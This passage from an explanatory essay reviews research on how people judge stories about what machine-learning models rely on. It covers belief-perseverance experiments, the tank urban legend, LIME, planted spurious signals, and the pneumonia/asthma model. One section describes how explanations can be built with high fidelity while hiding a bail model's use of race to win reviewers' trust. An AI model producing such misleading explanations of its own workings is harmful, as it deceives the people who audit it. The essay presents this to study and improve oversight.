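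In one question, students estimated the percentage of risky choices that successful and unsuccessful firefighters would make. The score is the first estimate minus the second. It ranges from −100 to 100, and a positive score means that the student associates risk-taking with success. The table gives the average scores for both experiments, and the last column gives the difference in average score between students who had read opposite case studies.

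| Experiment | What happened after the case studies | Risk-taking seemed to help | Risk-taking seemed to hurt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Explained, not told | 51.8 | −14.2 | 66.0 |
| First | Explained, then told | 36.0 | −1.3 | 37.3 |
| Second | Did not explain, not told | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Second | Explained, then told | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
| Second | Did not explain, told | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

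In the first experiment, students who knew that the evidence was fictitious still differed by 37 points depending on which version they had read. The ten students with no case evidence averaged 25.5, so most people probably start out thinking that firefighters should take some risks. The students who had read that risk-taking hurts still averaged about 27 points lower than this, which put them close to zero but not clearly negative.

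Anderson and colleagues say the beliefs survived virtually intact, because the drop after the students learned the truth was not statistically significant on a scale that combined this question with two others. That seems too strong, since the difference in the table fell by more than two-fifths, and groups of ten and twenty are too small to show that a drop of this size is only chance. In the second experiment, the drop was significant among students who hadn't written an explanation. So learning that the evidence was worthless does change people's minds, but much less than it should.

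The second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether explaining a belief makes it harder to give up. The experimenters asked only some students for a written explanation, and this time they told students that the firefighters' records and answers were both invented. On the combined scale, students who had explained the relationship held on to it more firmly. The effect was clearest when students predicted how successful and unsuccessful firefighters would answer five new dilemmas. On these predictions, the two groups who had written explanations differed by 67.6 points, compared with 36.0 for the two groups who had not. On the question in the table, explaining made no difference to students who had read that risk-taking helps, and the overall effect was not significant.

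Beliefs also survived among students who weren't asked to explain anything. They may have explained the case studies to themselves, as people often do, though the experiment can't confirm this. In the first experiment, students who gave a general reason why risk-taking should help or hurt kept their beliefs more than students who only restated the facts of the two cases. The second experiment found a weaker link in the same direction, which was not significant on its own.

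The students seem to have believed the experimenters. All of them could accurately describe what they had learned about the fictitious evidence, and none voiced any suspicion. They thought the invented cases had happened to illustrate a true relationship. Several worried that the experimenters would have trouble with students in the opposite condition, whose relationship seemed so implausible. One who had read that risk-taking helps thought it would be impossible to convince anybody of the reverse, although other students were writing explanations of the reverse at the time.

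Anderson and colleagues accept that keeping such a belief can be reasonable. A made-up case might remind someone of a real mechanism, or of real evidence they had given too little weight. But each student read randomly assigned case studies, and the true relationship cannot be both more positive and more negative than the students first thought. At least one group must have moved away from the truth, and there was no way to tell which from either group's explanations.

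### Explaining the opposite as a remedy

Explaining something can change people's beliefs about it even if there was never any evidence for it. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe a 1977 experiment in which people read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained why a patient might later, for example, commit suicide. The participants knew the event was hypothetical, but afterwards they thought it more likely. Later researchers found similar effects for elections and sporting events, and Anderson found in 1983 that people who had acquired a theory by explaining it were still more confident in it a week later.

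One account of why explaining something makes it seem more likely is that people judge likelihood by how easily reasons come to mind, and explaining it has just supplied some. Another is that people temporarily assume it is true while explaining it, and check how well the evidence fits without checking how well the same evidence would fit something else. Both accounts suggest that making people explain a different outcome as well would counteract the effect.

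Anderson tried this in 1982 with the firefighter task. After learning that the data were fictitious, some students wrote a second explanation, for the opposite relationship. This reduced the bias significantly, though they still leaned towards the relationship they had explained first. Before seeing any data, other students described how risk-taking might help and how it might hurt, which worked about as well. Hirt and Markman cite several experiments, including Anderson and Sechler's from 1986, as confirming that considering the opposite reduces the effect of explaining. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* also cites Anderson and Sechler's experiments in support, but warns that writing a second explanation takes considerable time and mental effort.

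In Hirt and Markman's experiments, explaining a second plausible outcome helped even when it was not the opposite of the first. This was because people then considered further possibilities that nobody had mentioned. The effect depended on how plausible they found the alternative, so explaining a far-fetched one may achieve little.

A company could easily use the remedy when reviewing a hiring model. Before anyone hears how browser choice relates to length of stay, each reviewer writes down why Firefox users might stay longer and why they might leave sooner. One reason for leaving sooner might be that people who look for a better browser also look for a better job. The exercise should make the reviewers less confident in whichever story fits the figures, but it can't show which story is true.

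The students in the firefighter experiments learned that their old evidence was worthless, but nobody gave them any real data about firefighters to replace it. The experiments therefore don't show that a story stops people from responding to new evidence.

### The tanks and the weather

All these experiments tested beliefs about the world. The students judged whether risk-taking goes with success, and nobody asked them what a predictive model relies on. The firefighter results don't show whether people are better or worse at judging stories about models.

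A popular story about a model has the same weakness, though the story is almost certainly false. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies every photograph correctly, including ones not used in training, but fails completely on a new set. Somebody then notices that the original photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The brightness of the photographs would be a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts well in the training data but fails when conditions change.

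Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the tank story, which disagree about which pictures were sunny. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who published the story in 1992, put the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. Neil Fraser's 1998 version reverses this. Versions in which the network has to tell one side's tanks from the other's also disagree. A software tutorial from 2000 has Soviet tanks in bright sun and American ones on a cloudy day, while a 2017 version in the *New York Times* has the American tanks in the sun and the Russian ones under cloud.

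Some people who tell the story also explain the weather. Alexander Harrowell wrote in 2017 that the Red Army usually trained in good weather, and that satellites could see its tanks only through a clear sky. In Gordon Rugg's 2007 version, the NATO tanks stood in the Arizona sun and the Warsaw Pact tanks stood on the steppes on grey winter days. A reader who saw only one of these accounts would have no reason to doubt it.

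Most people who tell the story conclude that a network may learn to detect brightness instead of tanks. That lesson is the same whichever pictures were bright, so they had little reason to remember that detail correctly. But the story's popularity isn't evidence that any network ever did this. Branwen found no original source and thinks the story probably grew out of a question at a conference in the early 1960s. In an email reproduced in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk about a network that could detect tanks. He said at the talk that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, and suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim, but his account doesn't indicate that anybody checked.

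Fredkin's suggestion was a reasonable hypothesis about what a model relied on, and Branwen believes that people came to present it as fact as they retold it. The talk was probably about an Army-sponsored project by Laveen Kanal and a colleague, who had been interested in correcting their images for brightness. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which prevented the researchers from publishing their results. If this was the project, the most memorable explanation spread while Fredkin's question had no public answer.

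Real experiments can also change in the retelling. Branwen quotes a 2017 article about a network that was supposed to distinguish wolves from dogs but learned to look for snow. The article presents this as a training mistake, but the researchers had deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. In their pictures, the wolves were in the snow. Huskies pull sleds, so a version with the huskies in the snow would sound just as natural, and a reader who had forgotten which animal it was could not tell from which version made more sense.

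### How much a story should change the odds

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a model uses a certain link between an input and the outcome, and she finds a plausible story for the link. How much more confident should she be? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds after = odds before × (chance of finding a story if the model uses the link ÷ chance of finding one if it does not)

Say she starts with a 50% probability that a model uses a given link, and expects to find a story for 90% of the links it uses and 80% of those it doesn't. Finding a story multiplies her odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, which raises the probability to about 53%. If the model uses 100 of 200 links, for example, she would find stories for 90 of the links it uses and 80 of those it doesn't, so the model would use 90 of the 170 links with stories.

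The 90% and 80% are assumptions, not measurements from the firefighter experiments. But those experiments and Lazarsfeld's list make a high second figure believable, since people readily explained made-up relationships. If the second figure were 60%, the probability would rise to 60%, still a modest gain for a story that may feel conclusive.

With the original figures, the reviewer would learn more from failing to find a story than from finding one. She would fail for 10% of the links that the model uses and 20% of those it doesn't, so a failure would lower the probability that the model uses a link from 50% to 33%. This agrees with the common reaction to shoe size as a predictor of loan repayment. But this result depends on the model using mostly links that people find sensible. Selbst and Barocas argue that machine learning is most valuable where it finds true patterns that exceed human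 imagination, which seem strange to people rather than right or wrong. If a model uses many such patterns, the reviewer might find stories for only 80% of the links it uses. The ratio would then be exactly 1, so neither finding a story nor failing to find one should change her mind.

The ratio can be high if someone uses the story to predict a specific result before seeing it, and the prediction would probably fail if the model did not use the link. For example, a supplier might give an employer estimates of how likely applicants are to stay, but refuse to disclose the model's inputs. A manager suspects that the model uses which browser an applicant has. She learns that the local libraries and job centres are about to make Firefox the only browser on their machines. Only 20% of the applicants who use those machines now use a non-default browser. If the model works like the browser model in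 the invented example, its average estimate for these applicants will rise from 47.5% to 55.6%.

The manager writes down in advance that the average will rise by about eight points for applicants from those machines and hardly change for anyone else. If the model uses the browser in this way, the prediction might have a 90% chance of coming true. If it doesn't, the chance of such a rise in that month and only at those sites is perhaps 5%. The ratio is 18, so a correct prediction would raise her confidence that the model uses the browser this way from 50% to about 95%. A wrong one would lower it to about 10%. A vague prediction that some estimates will change would hardly affect her confidence, because it would come true anyway.

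A correct prediction would be good evidence that the model uses the browser, or something that changed along with it. It would not support the story that Firefox users show initiative, because someone who thinks the browser is only a proxy for owning a computer would have predicted the same rise.

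## Experiments that compare explanations with what the model is known to use

To test what people believe about a model, and not just about the world, researchers must already know what the model relies on. Some write the model as a short list of readable rules. Others rig the training data so that the model learns a particular shortcut, then check that it did. The researchers show people an explanation and ask them whether they trust the model, what they think it uses, or whether they agree with its answers. They can then see whether an explanation that convinces people is also faithful to the model.

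### Wolves, huskies and snow

The wolf and husky classifier comes from an experiment of this kind, though people later retold it as a training mistake. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained it on 20 photographs they had picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

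The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They looked at ten of the classifier's answers, of which eight were right. The two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions after seeing the ten pictures with explanations from LIME, a feature attribution method that the paper introduced. LIME fits a simple linear model that imitates the classifier on inputs close to the one being explained. For a picture, it shows the regions that contribute most to the answer and greys out the rest.

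Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations helped, but nearly half the students had already thought of snow along with other patterns, and for them the explanations showed which of several plausible ideas was right. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. They also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and answering the same questions again may have made some students think harder about the two mistakes.

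A larger experiment in the same paper used a text classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right for 94% of the posts in the test set, partly because of accidents in the data. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. The researchers trained another version after removing many of the accidental clues, and it was less accurate on the posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). They then showed explanations of both versions to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Most of the workers correctly picked the version that did better on the web pages, although the other version was more accurate on the posts.

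These workers had no training in machine learning. They judged by plausibility and rejected a classifier whose important words had nothing to do with religion. This worked because the explanations were reasonably faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues had tested LIME on simple models that use at most ten words from any product review, and it recovered more than 90% of those words.

### One bail model and three explanations of it

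Plausibility is a much worse guide if somebody has chosen the explanation to please its readers. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether the defendant will flee or commit another crime while on bail. The students most wanted to include previous time in jail and failures to appear in court, and most wanted to exclude race and gender.

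The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. It was a set of if-then rules trained on the records of about 32,000 defendants. They also wrote three other sets of rules as explanations of the model. Each gave the same answer as the model for at least 97% of defendants in the test data. This rate of agreement is called *fidelity*.

In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

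| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

There were only about ten students in each row, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but both figures are much too far above 10% for chance to explain. All the students judged the same model, which relied on race and gender, and their trust depended on whether the explanation mentioned those features. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the warning seems to have had little effect.

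The students' reasoning was sound if the explanation was faithful, but even a fidelity of 98% doesn't show that it was, because fidelity only compares outputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two inputs, x1 and x2, that are always equal, like the readings of the two thermometers in the greenhouse. If the model answers "yes" when x2 is at least zero, an explanation that uses x1 instead will match it every time.

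Real inputs don't match this well, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also work out how closely an explanation without the forbidden inputs can imitate a model that uses them. The answer depends on three quantities:

- a is how often the best explanation of any kind disagrees with the model.
- b is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute model that meets people's wishes about which inputs to use.
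- c is the extra disagreement that arises when an explanation of the substitute must meet those wishes too.

Some acceptable-looking explanation will then disagree with the original model in at most this share of cases:

a + 2b + c

The b counts twice because the proof goes from the original model to the substitute and back. If a and b are both 1% and c is zero, someone can write an explanation that never mentions race and has at least 97% fidelity. This requires a small b, which is possible when the permitted inputs together reveal the forbidden ones, as a person's postcode may reveal their race.

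An intervention that changed only the race in a defendant's file would have shown that the two explanations without race were misleading, because the model's answer would change for some defendants and the explanations' answers would not. Lakkaraju and Bastani used a less direct method with the six remaining students, letting them query the model through an interactive tool, for example about how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model.

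### Explanations that came from somewhere else

The misleading bail explanations looked sensible. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) found little sign that people are more careful with an explanation that looks absurd. They asked 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers to guess people's ages from photographs, in most cases with the help of a model's estimate. Some workers also saw a map of the pixels that had supposedly mattered most to the estimate.

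The estimates always came from the same fairly good model, but the maps differed between groups. One group saw the model's own maps, which mainly highlighted the eyes and lines in the face. Another saw maps from a second model, which the researchers had trained on photographs altered so that the background's brightness depended on the person's age. Those maps often highlighted the background as well as the face. A third saw random highlights around the edge of the picture, away from the face.

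Without help, people's guesses were wrong by 10.0 years on average. The estimate alone reduced the average error to 8.4 years. With a map added, the error was 8.0 years for the model's own maps, 8.5 for the other model's and 8.7 for the random ones, but none of the differences between the maps was statistically significant. The error was also 8.0 years when the researchers simply introduced the model as a fallible teammate called Pat.

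Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's estimates. The maps made no significant difference to this either, even when the estimate was bad. The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect, since random maps could have moved guesses up to 1.48 years further from the estimate and still be within its margins of error.

A single question asked people how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. The average ratings were 5.37 out of 7 for the genuine maps, 5.05 for the other model's and 4.71 for the random highlights. These ratings are hard to interpret because a coloured patch on a wall may be easy to understand without being reasonable. Some participants noticed that something was wrong. One wrote that the model had done a poor job of recognising faces, "but the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

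That participant's decision was a fair one, since the random highlights had nothing to do with the model and its estimates really were better than most people's guesses. But the participants had no way to know this. As far as they could tell, the model was working out people's ages from the wallpaper, yet most of them went on using it much as before.

### Planted signals, with and without a hint

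Snow is easy to see, and many of the graduate students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when nobody knows what to look for, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three kinds of signal in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only for children in one age group, so a model could recognise the group by it.

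The researchers confirmed each model's reliance before looking at any explanation. They took pictures that had no tag and that the model did not assign to the tagged group, added the tag, and counted how many the model now assigned to that group. They classed a model as relying on the signal if the share was above 85%, and as normal if the share was below 10% for all three signals and every group. This intervention works whether or not anyone finds the tag sensible to use.

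They then tested four attribution methods that produce maps. Maps from the hand models that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to a map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means the two are identical. The methods did much worse with the blur, where scores were 0.13 to 0.21. The methods also highlighted the tag for models that ignored it. On dog photographs with a tag, maps from these normal models scored 0.73 to 0.81, while maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a model uses it.

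If the auditor has only ordinary pictures, the maps cannot highlight the tag, because the pictures don't contain it. For three of the four methods, reliance on the tag did change the maps of ordinary pictures, which had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 between the two kinds of model. But an auditor usually has one model to inspect and no normal model to compare it with, and so would not know that its maps were unusual.

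The researchers also tried methods that do not produce maps. TCAV measures how sensitive a model's answer is to a concept, which the user defines by supplying example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but struggled with the blur. When they did not test for the planted signal, the scores for other concepts did not reveal that the model relied on it. A program that looks for concepts automatically by cutting pictures into pieces isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples.

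In the final experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told half the groups about possible planted signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Model using the signal, no hint | Model using the signal, hint |
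|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people without a hint could not reject the faulty models with any of the methods, and that people with a hint could do so only with TCAV. This is fair if rejecting a model means rating it below 3. But the explanations were of some use, since without a hint all three methods lowered the median rating of the faulty models from 4 to 3. The hint lowered the ratings of people using TCAV by a point for both kinds of model. It may have made them more suspicious in general without making them better at telling the models apart, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

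These results fit with the success of the husky experiment. An explanation can confirm a suspicion about something visible, but it is much less likely to make people suspect something they had not thought of. The experiments cover only image models, and other explanation methods might do better.

### How intuition decides whether people agree with a model

In all these experiments, people brought their own ideas about which facts ought to matter. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that explanations cannot help people spot a model's mistakes without such ideas. An explanation computed from the model alone describes how the model works, not whether its answer is right. Suppose a news classifier highlights the word "basketball". An alien with no knowledge of human language could learn that the model connects the word with sport, but could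 not judge whether that connection is correct.

They tested the role of intuition by preventing some participants from using it. 242 people guessed whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, after seeing the person's age and education, a model's prediction and a note of which of the two facts mattered more. The researchers made up the predictions and explanations to control how well these fitted common sense. For 106 of the participants, they relabelled age and education as "feature A" and "feature B". People tend to accept a prediction more often when they can't judge it by intuition, and these participants agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the real labels.

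Another comparison included 70 participants who thought that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. They saw the same kinds of prediction with different explanations. For example, a prediction that a young person with a master's degree has a high income might be explained by her education, which makes sense, or by her age, which doesn't. Participants agreed with 90.71% of predictions with sensible explanations and 83.57% of those with strange ones.

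A plausible explanation made people about seven percentage points more likely to agree with the model's prediction, but the prediction itself mattered far more. When the model predicted the opposite of what these participants would have expected, such as a low income for the person with the master's degree, they agreed only 22% to 25% of the time.

Intuition can also lead people to reject a real association because it seems absurd. Chen, Feng and colleagues mention a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. Paid workers wrote all the fake reviews in the data about hotels in Chicago, and they were less likely than real guests to mention details such as the street. The word is useful for those reviews, though it would probably be a shortcut anywhere else.

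In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) listened to 26 people think aloud as they worked with real models. Half guessed people's incomes from personal details, and the others guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each person first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a model's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was a LIME attribution, and for the other eight it was the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's predictions and the correct answers. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on ten and wrong on six.

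The model's accuracy on these cases was therefore 62.5%, and the participants' accuracy without help was about 60%. The participants' accuracy was 61% for incomes and 64% for professions when they saw attributions, and 71% for both when they saw similar cases. Most of the difference between attributions and similar cases comes from the model's mistakes. Participants saw a wrong prediction with an attribution 78 times. They had been right 31 of those times when working alone, but only 16 with the model's help. They also saw a wrong prediction with similar cases 78 times, and their right answers fell from 38 to 34.

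Participants gave up a correct answer after seeing an attribution 18 times, and the recordings suggest why. In eight cases, the participant admitted to having little idea of the answer. In six, the explanation seemed reasonable, and in the other four, the participant disagreed with the explanation but followed the model anyway.

Intuition also helped people reject the model's wrong predictions. Chen, Liao and colleagues describe three ways this happened: participants had a strong opinion about the answer, they saw that the model was weighing a fact wrongly, or they noticed signs that it was unreliable for this kind of case. One participant correctly rejected the prediction that somebody was a teacher. The biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, and so did the biographies of the two similar people, who were both professors. The model's past mistakes were an especially useful sign. When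 it was wrong about the case in question and had also been wrong about both similar cases, participants reached the right answer 20 times out of 23.

The similar cases gave people evidence of how the model had performed, which an attribution does not include. But 26 people is a small sample, most of them had experience with machine learning, and the models made more mistakes in the experiment than they normally would. Both studies also measured whether people agreed with a model, not whether they knew what it relied on. Someone could reject every wrong answer without knowing how the model produced it.

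### Narratives written by language models

Many people find attributions hard to read, so researchers have begun using language models to turn them into prose. In *Tell Me a Story!* (2023), Martens and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the Shapley values for a prediction, such as the rejection of a loan application, and asked for a narrative. They did the same with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises the results. General users found the narrative more convincing than the bare explanation in 93% of cases for Shapley values and 90% for counterfactuals. With Shapley values, the narratives also greatly improved people's scores on questions about the model's reasoning, but did not affect whether people agreed with its decisions.

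A Shapley value gives a feature credit without giving a reason, and the narrative often adds one. If a short employment history counted against an applicant, the text might explain that this suggests an unstable income. The added reason makes the explanation more convincing, but it comes from the language model's general knowledge, not the loan model. *How good is my story?* (2024) points out that nobody can check such additions against the original Shapley values. As a partial substitute, it explores measures such as *perplexity*, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. But predictable text is text that sounds normal, so perplexity is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

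A researcher could test such a measure by altering the attributions. She could reverse the order of importance in a table of Shapley values and flip the signs, so that an input that raised the output appears to have lowered it. She could then ask a language model to write one narrative from the altered table and another from the true one, and compare their scores. If the scores are similar, the measure cannot show which narrative describes the loan model.

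Other parts of a narrative are easy to check. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), which uses several language-model programs together, checks each narrative against the original table for the order, values and signs of the inputs. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) makes similar checks on narratives from several language models. All of them got at least 90% of the values right on every dataset. The two most expensive models were the most faithful overall, but the two small ones got the sign right only 71% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

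Sign errors were most common for a set of German loan applications in which three facts sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour: having no current account, having no known savings and having a credit history labelled "critical". The narratives often presented these facts as reasons for refusal, as most people would expect. When nothing in the data seemed to support a refusal, the language model sometimes made up a reason. A reviewer who judged the narratives by how sensible they sound would probably prefer the wrong ones. The errors also affect some groups of applicants more than others, because the facts that trigger them are more common in those groups.

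A narrative that reports every credit correctly is still only as faithful to the model as the credits are. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the credits for 116 features inside a model with the effects of changing those features. Features with more credit tended to have larger effects, but the correlation was weak (0.26 to 0.28). The credits had no significant correlation with the direction of the effect, so an accurate summary of them could easily mislead readers about which way a feature pushes the output.

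### Testing the cause before judging the story

An alternative is to first find out what affects the output, and only then ask whether it makes sense. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, do this for models that classify pictures. They start with a list of 150 to 300 concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest", and find the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to each. They then erase concepts from the model's internal representation of a picture and see whether the model's answer changes.

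The method produces two kinds of explanation. An *abductive* explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to keep the answer the same when the researchers erase every other concept on the list. A *contrastive* explanation is a set whose removal changes the answer. Both sets must be minimal, with no superfluous concepts. Because the researchers can erase several concepts together, they can find cases where the model relies on either of two concepts, so removing just one has no effect.

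For some correctly classified pictures of ships, keeping only the concept "harbour" was enough to preserve the model's answer, and the same was true of "forest" for some pictures of deer. Canizales and colleagues ask whether the concepts are relevant to the task, which they call plausibility, only after this test. They can therefore test concepts that don't seem sensible, and they credit a sensible one only if erasing or keeping it affects the answer.

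The method still leaves some room for human choice. For pictures of lakes that one model had mistaken for pasture, one search returned an average of more than 10,000 sufficient sets of concepts per picture. Someone free to pick among them could easily find one that makes a good story. Canizales and colleagues instead count how often each explanation recurs across pictures, and find that a few short ones cover most of the pictures.

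The search also cannot detect that a model relies on hospital tags if "hospital tag" is not on the list of concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with TCAV. Erasing one concept may also disturb others. To keep the search manageable, the researchers assume that restoring an erased concept never turns a prediction away from the original answer, and they give some evidence for this in an appendix.

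Judging plausibility is still not easy, even as the last step. Deer live in forests, so a reviewer might well accept "forest" as a relevant concept. But the forest is background, as the snow was for the wolves, and a classifier that needs only the forest may fail to recognise a deer on a beach.

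## Medical prediction models that relied on something unexpected

Shortcuts arise in hospital data without anyone planting them. Sicker patients get more tests, more intensive treatment and scans on different machines, so their records contain many clues that they are ill besides the signs of the illness itself. A model trained on these records may rely on such clues even when a plausible medical story suggests it relies on something else.

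### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

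In the data, asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, even though asthma makes breathing harder. Caruana and colleagues explain that this was because the asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well.

The rule therefore predicts deaths well under ordinary care, but it is dangerous to use it to decide who can go home. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care but 20% would die at home, and that 11% of other patients die. If all the asthmatic patients in the records went to intensive care, a model trained on those records will correctly predict a 5% death rate for them, lower than for other patients. If a hospital then sends asthmatic patients home because of that low figure, 20% of them will die.

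The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset their *AUC* was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers still chose logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could correct it by changing one weight. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the pattern. Caruana and colleagues report no test of this, although changing the asthma entry in some patients' files would have shown whether the networks relied on it. The researchers worried mainly about patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got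 especially intensive care, a network might recommend sending them home.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 inputs. Of these patients, 1,542 died. The researchers used a type of model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable:

risk score = baseline + f1(age) + f2(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

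Each f is a graph of how much an input, or a pair of inputs, raises or lowers the score. Adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. Random forests and LogitBoost, which each combine many small models, are much harder to read and were slightly less accurate on the 4,352 patients in the test set.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
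| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Readable model, single inputs only | 0.854 |
| Readable model, with pairs of inputs | 0.858 |

The readable model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. The graph of its asthma term is direct evidence that it relies on this pattern, because its score is just the sum of such terms. An expert can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the term from the finished model is better than training a new model without the asthma input, since the new model might partly recover the pattern from related inputs such as wheezing. Redrawing the term requires guessing how much asthma should raise the risk, because the records presumably include few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care.

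The treatment explanation is probably right, but Caruana and colleagues state it without testing it. None of the 46 inputs records whether a patient went to intensive care or what treatment they got. Another possible explanation is that asthmatic patients watch their breathing closely and come to hospital while their pneumonia is still mild. If that were the whole explanation, some of them could go home safely, and raising their risk score would be a mistake. To choose between the explanations, researchers would have to compare asthmatic patients with equally ill patients who don't have asthma and got the same care.

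Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, similar patterns that the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues are more cautious about these two. They only suspect that these patients got earlier and more aggressive care, and they would edit the terms if further investigation confirmed it.

### If the model had used skin cancer

Intuition helped in the asthma case because people who read the rule could see that its direction was wrong for deciding who needs a hospital bed, and they looked for the reason. Selbst and Barocas ask what an expert could have said if the model had used skin cancer instead of asthma.

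A rule about skin cancer would probably not alarm a reviewer, whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. If it lowered the risk, she might suppose that these patients see doctors often and get early treatment for pneumonia. If it raised the risk, she might suppose that the cancer or its treatment had weakened their immune systems. Selbst and Barocas call a phenomenon counterintuitive if it is the opposite of what people expect, and nonintuitive if intuitive reasoning about it isn't possible. People caught the asthma rule because it was counterintuitive. A skin-cancer rule would be closer to nonintuitive, and a harmful one could easily have reached patients.

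The pneumonia model's predicted risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, because it changes people's activity, health insurance and willingness to seek care early. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an artefact of the model, and they propose training on other samples to see whether it persists. The graph of risk against age shows that the model relies on age in this way, but it doesn't show which explanations are correct.

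Reading every term also becomes impractical as models grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model that uses 3,956 inputs to predict whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They examined only the six inputs that contributed most to the prediction for each of three patients. For one high-risk patient, all six were drugs, several of them for cancer, and the researchers inferred that the cancer might not be responding well to treatment. That inference is reasonable, but the model contains only the association between doses and readmission. The researchers point out that human experts have to supply the causes.

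### The hour of a blood test

Another graph in the pneumonia model shows a lower risk for patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen test, which measures kidney function. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors don't usually order the test for people who look healthy. A missing result is therefore evidence of how healthy the patient looked to a doctor.

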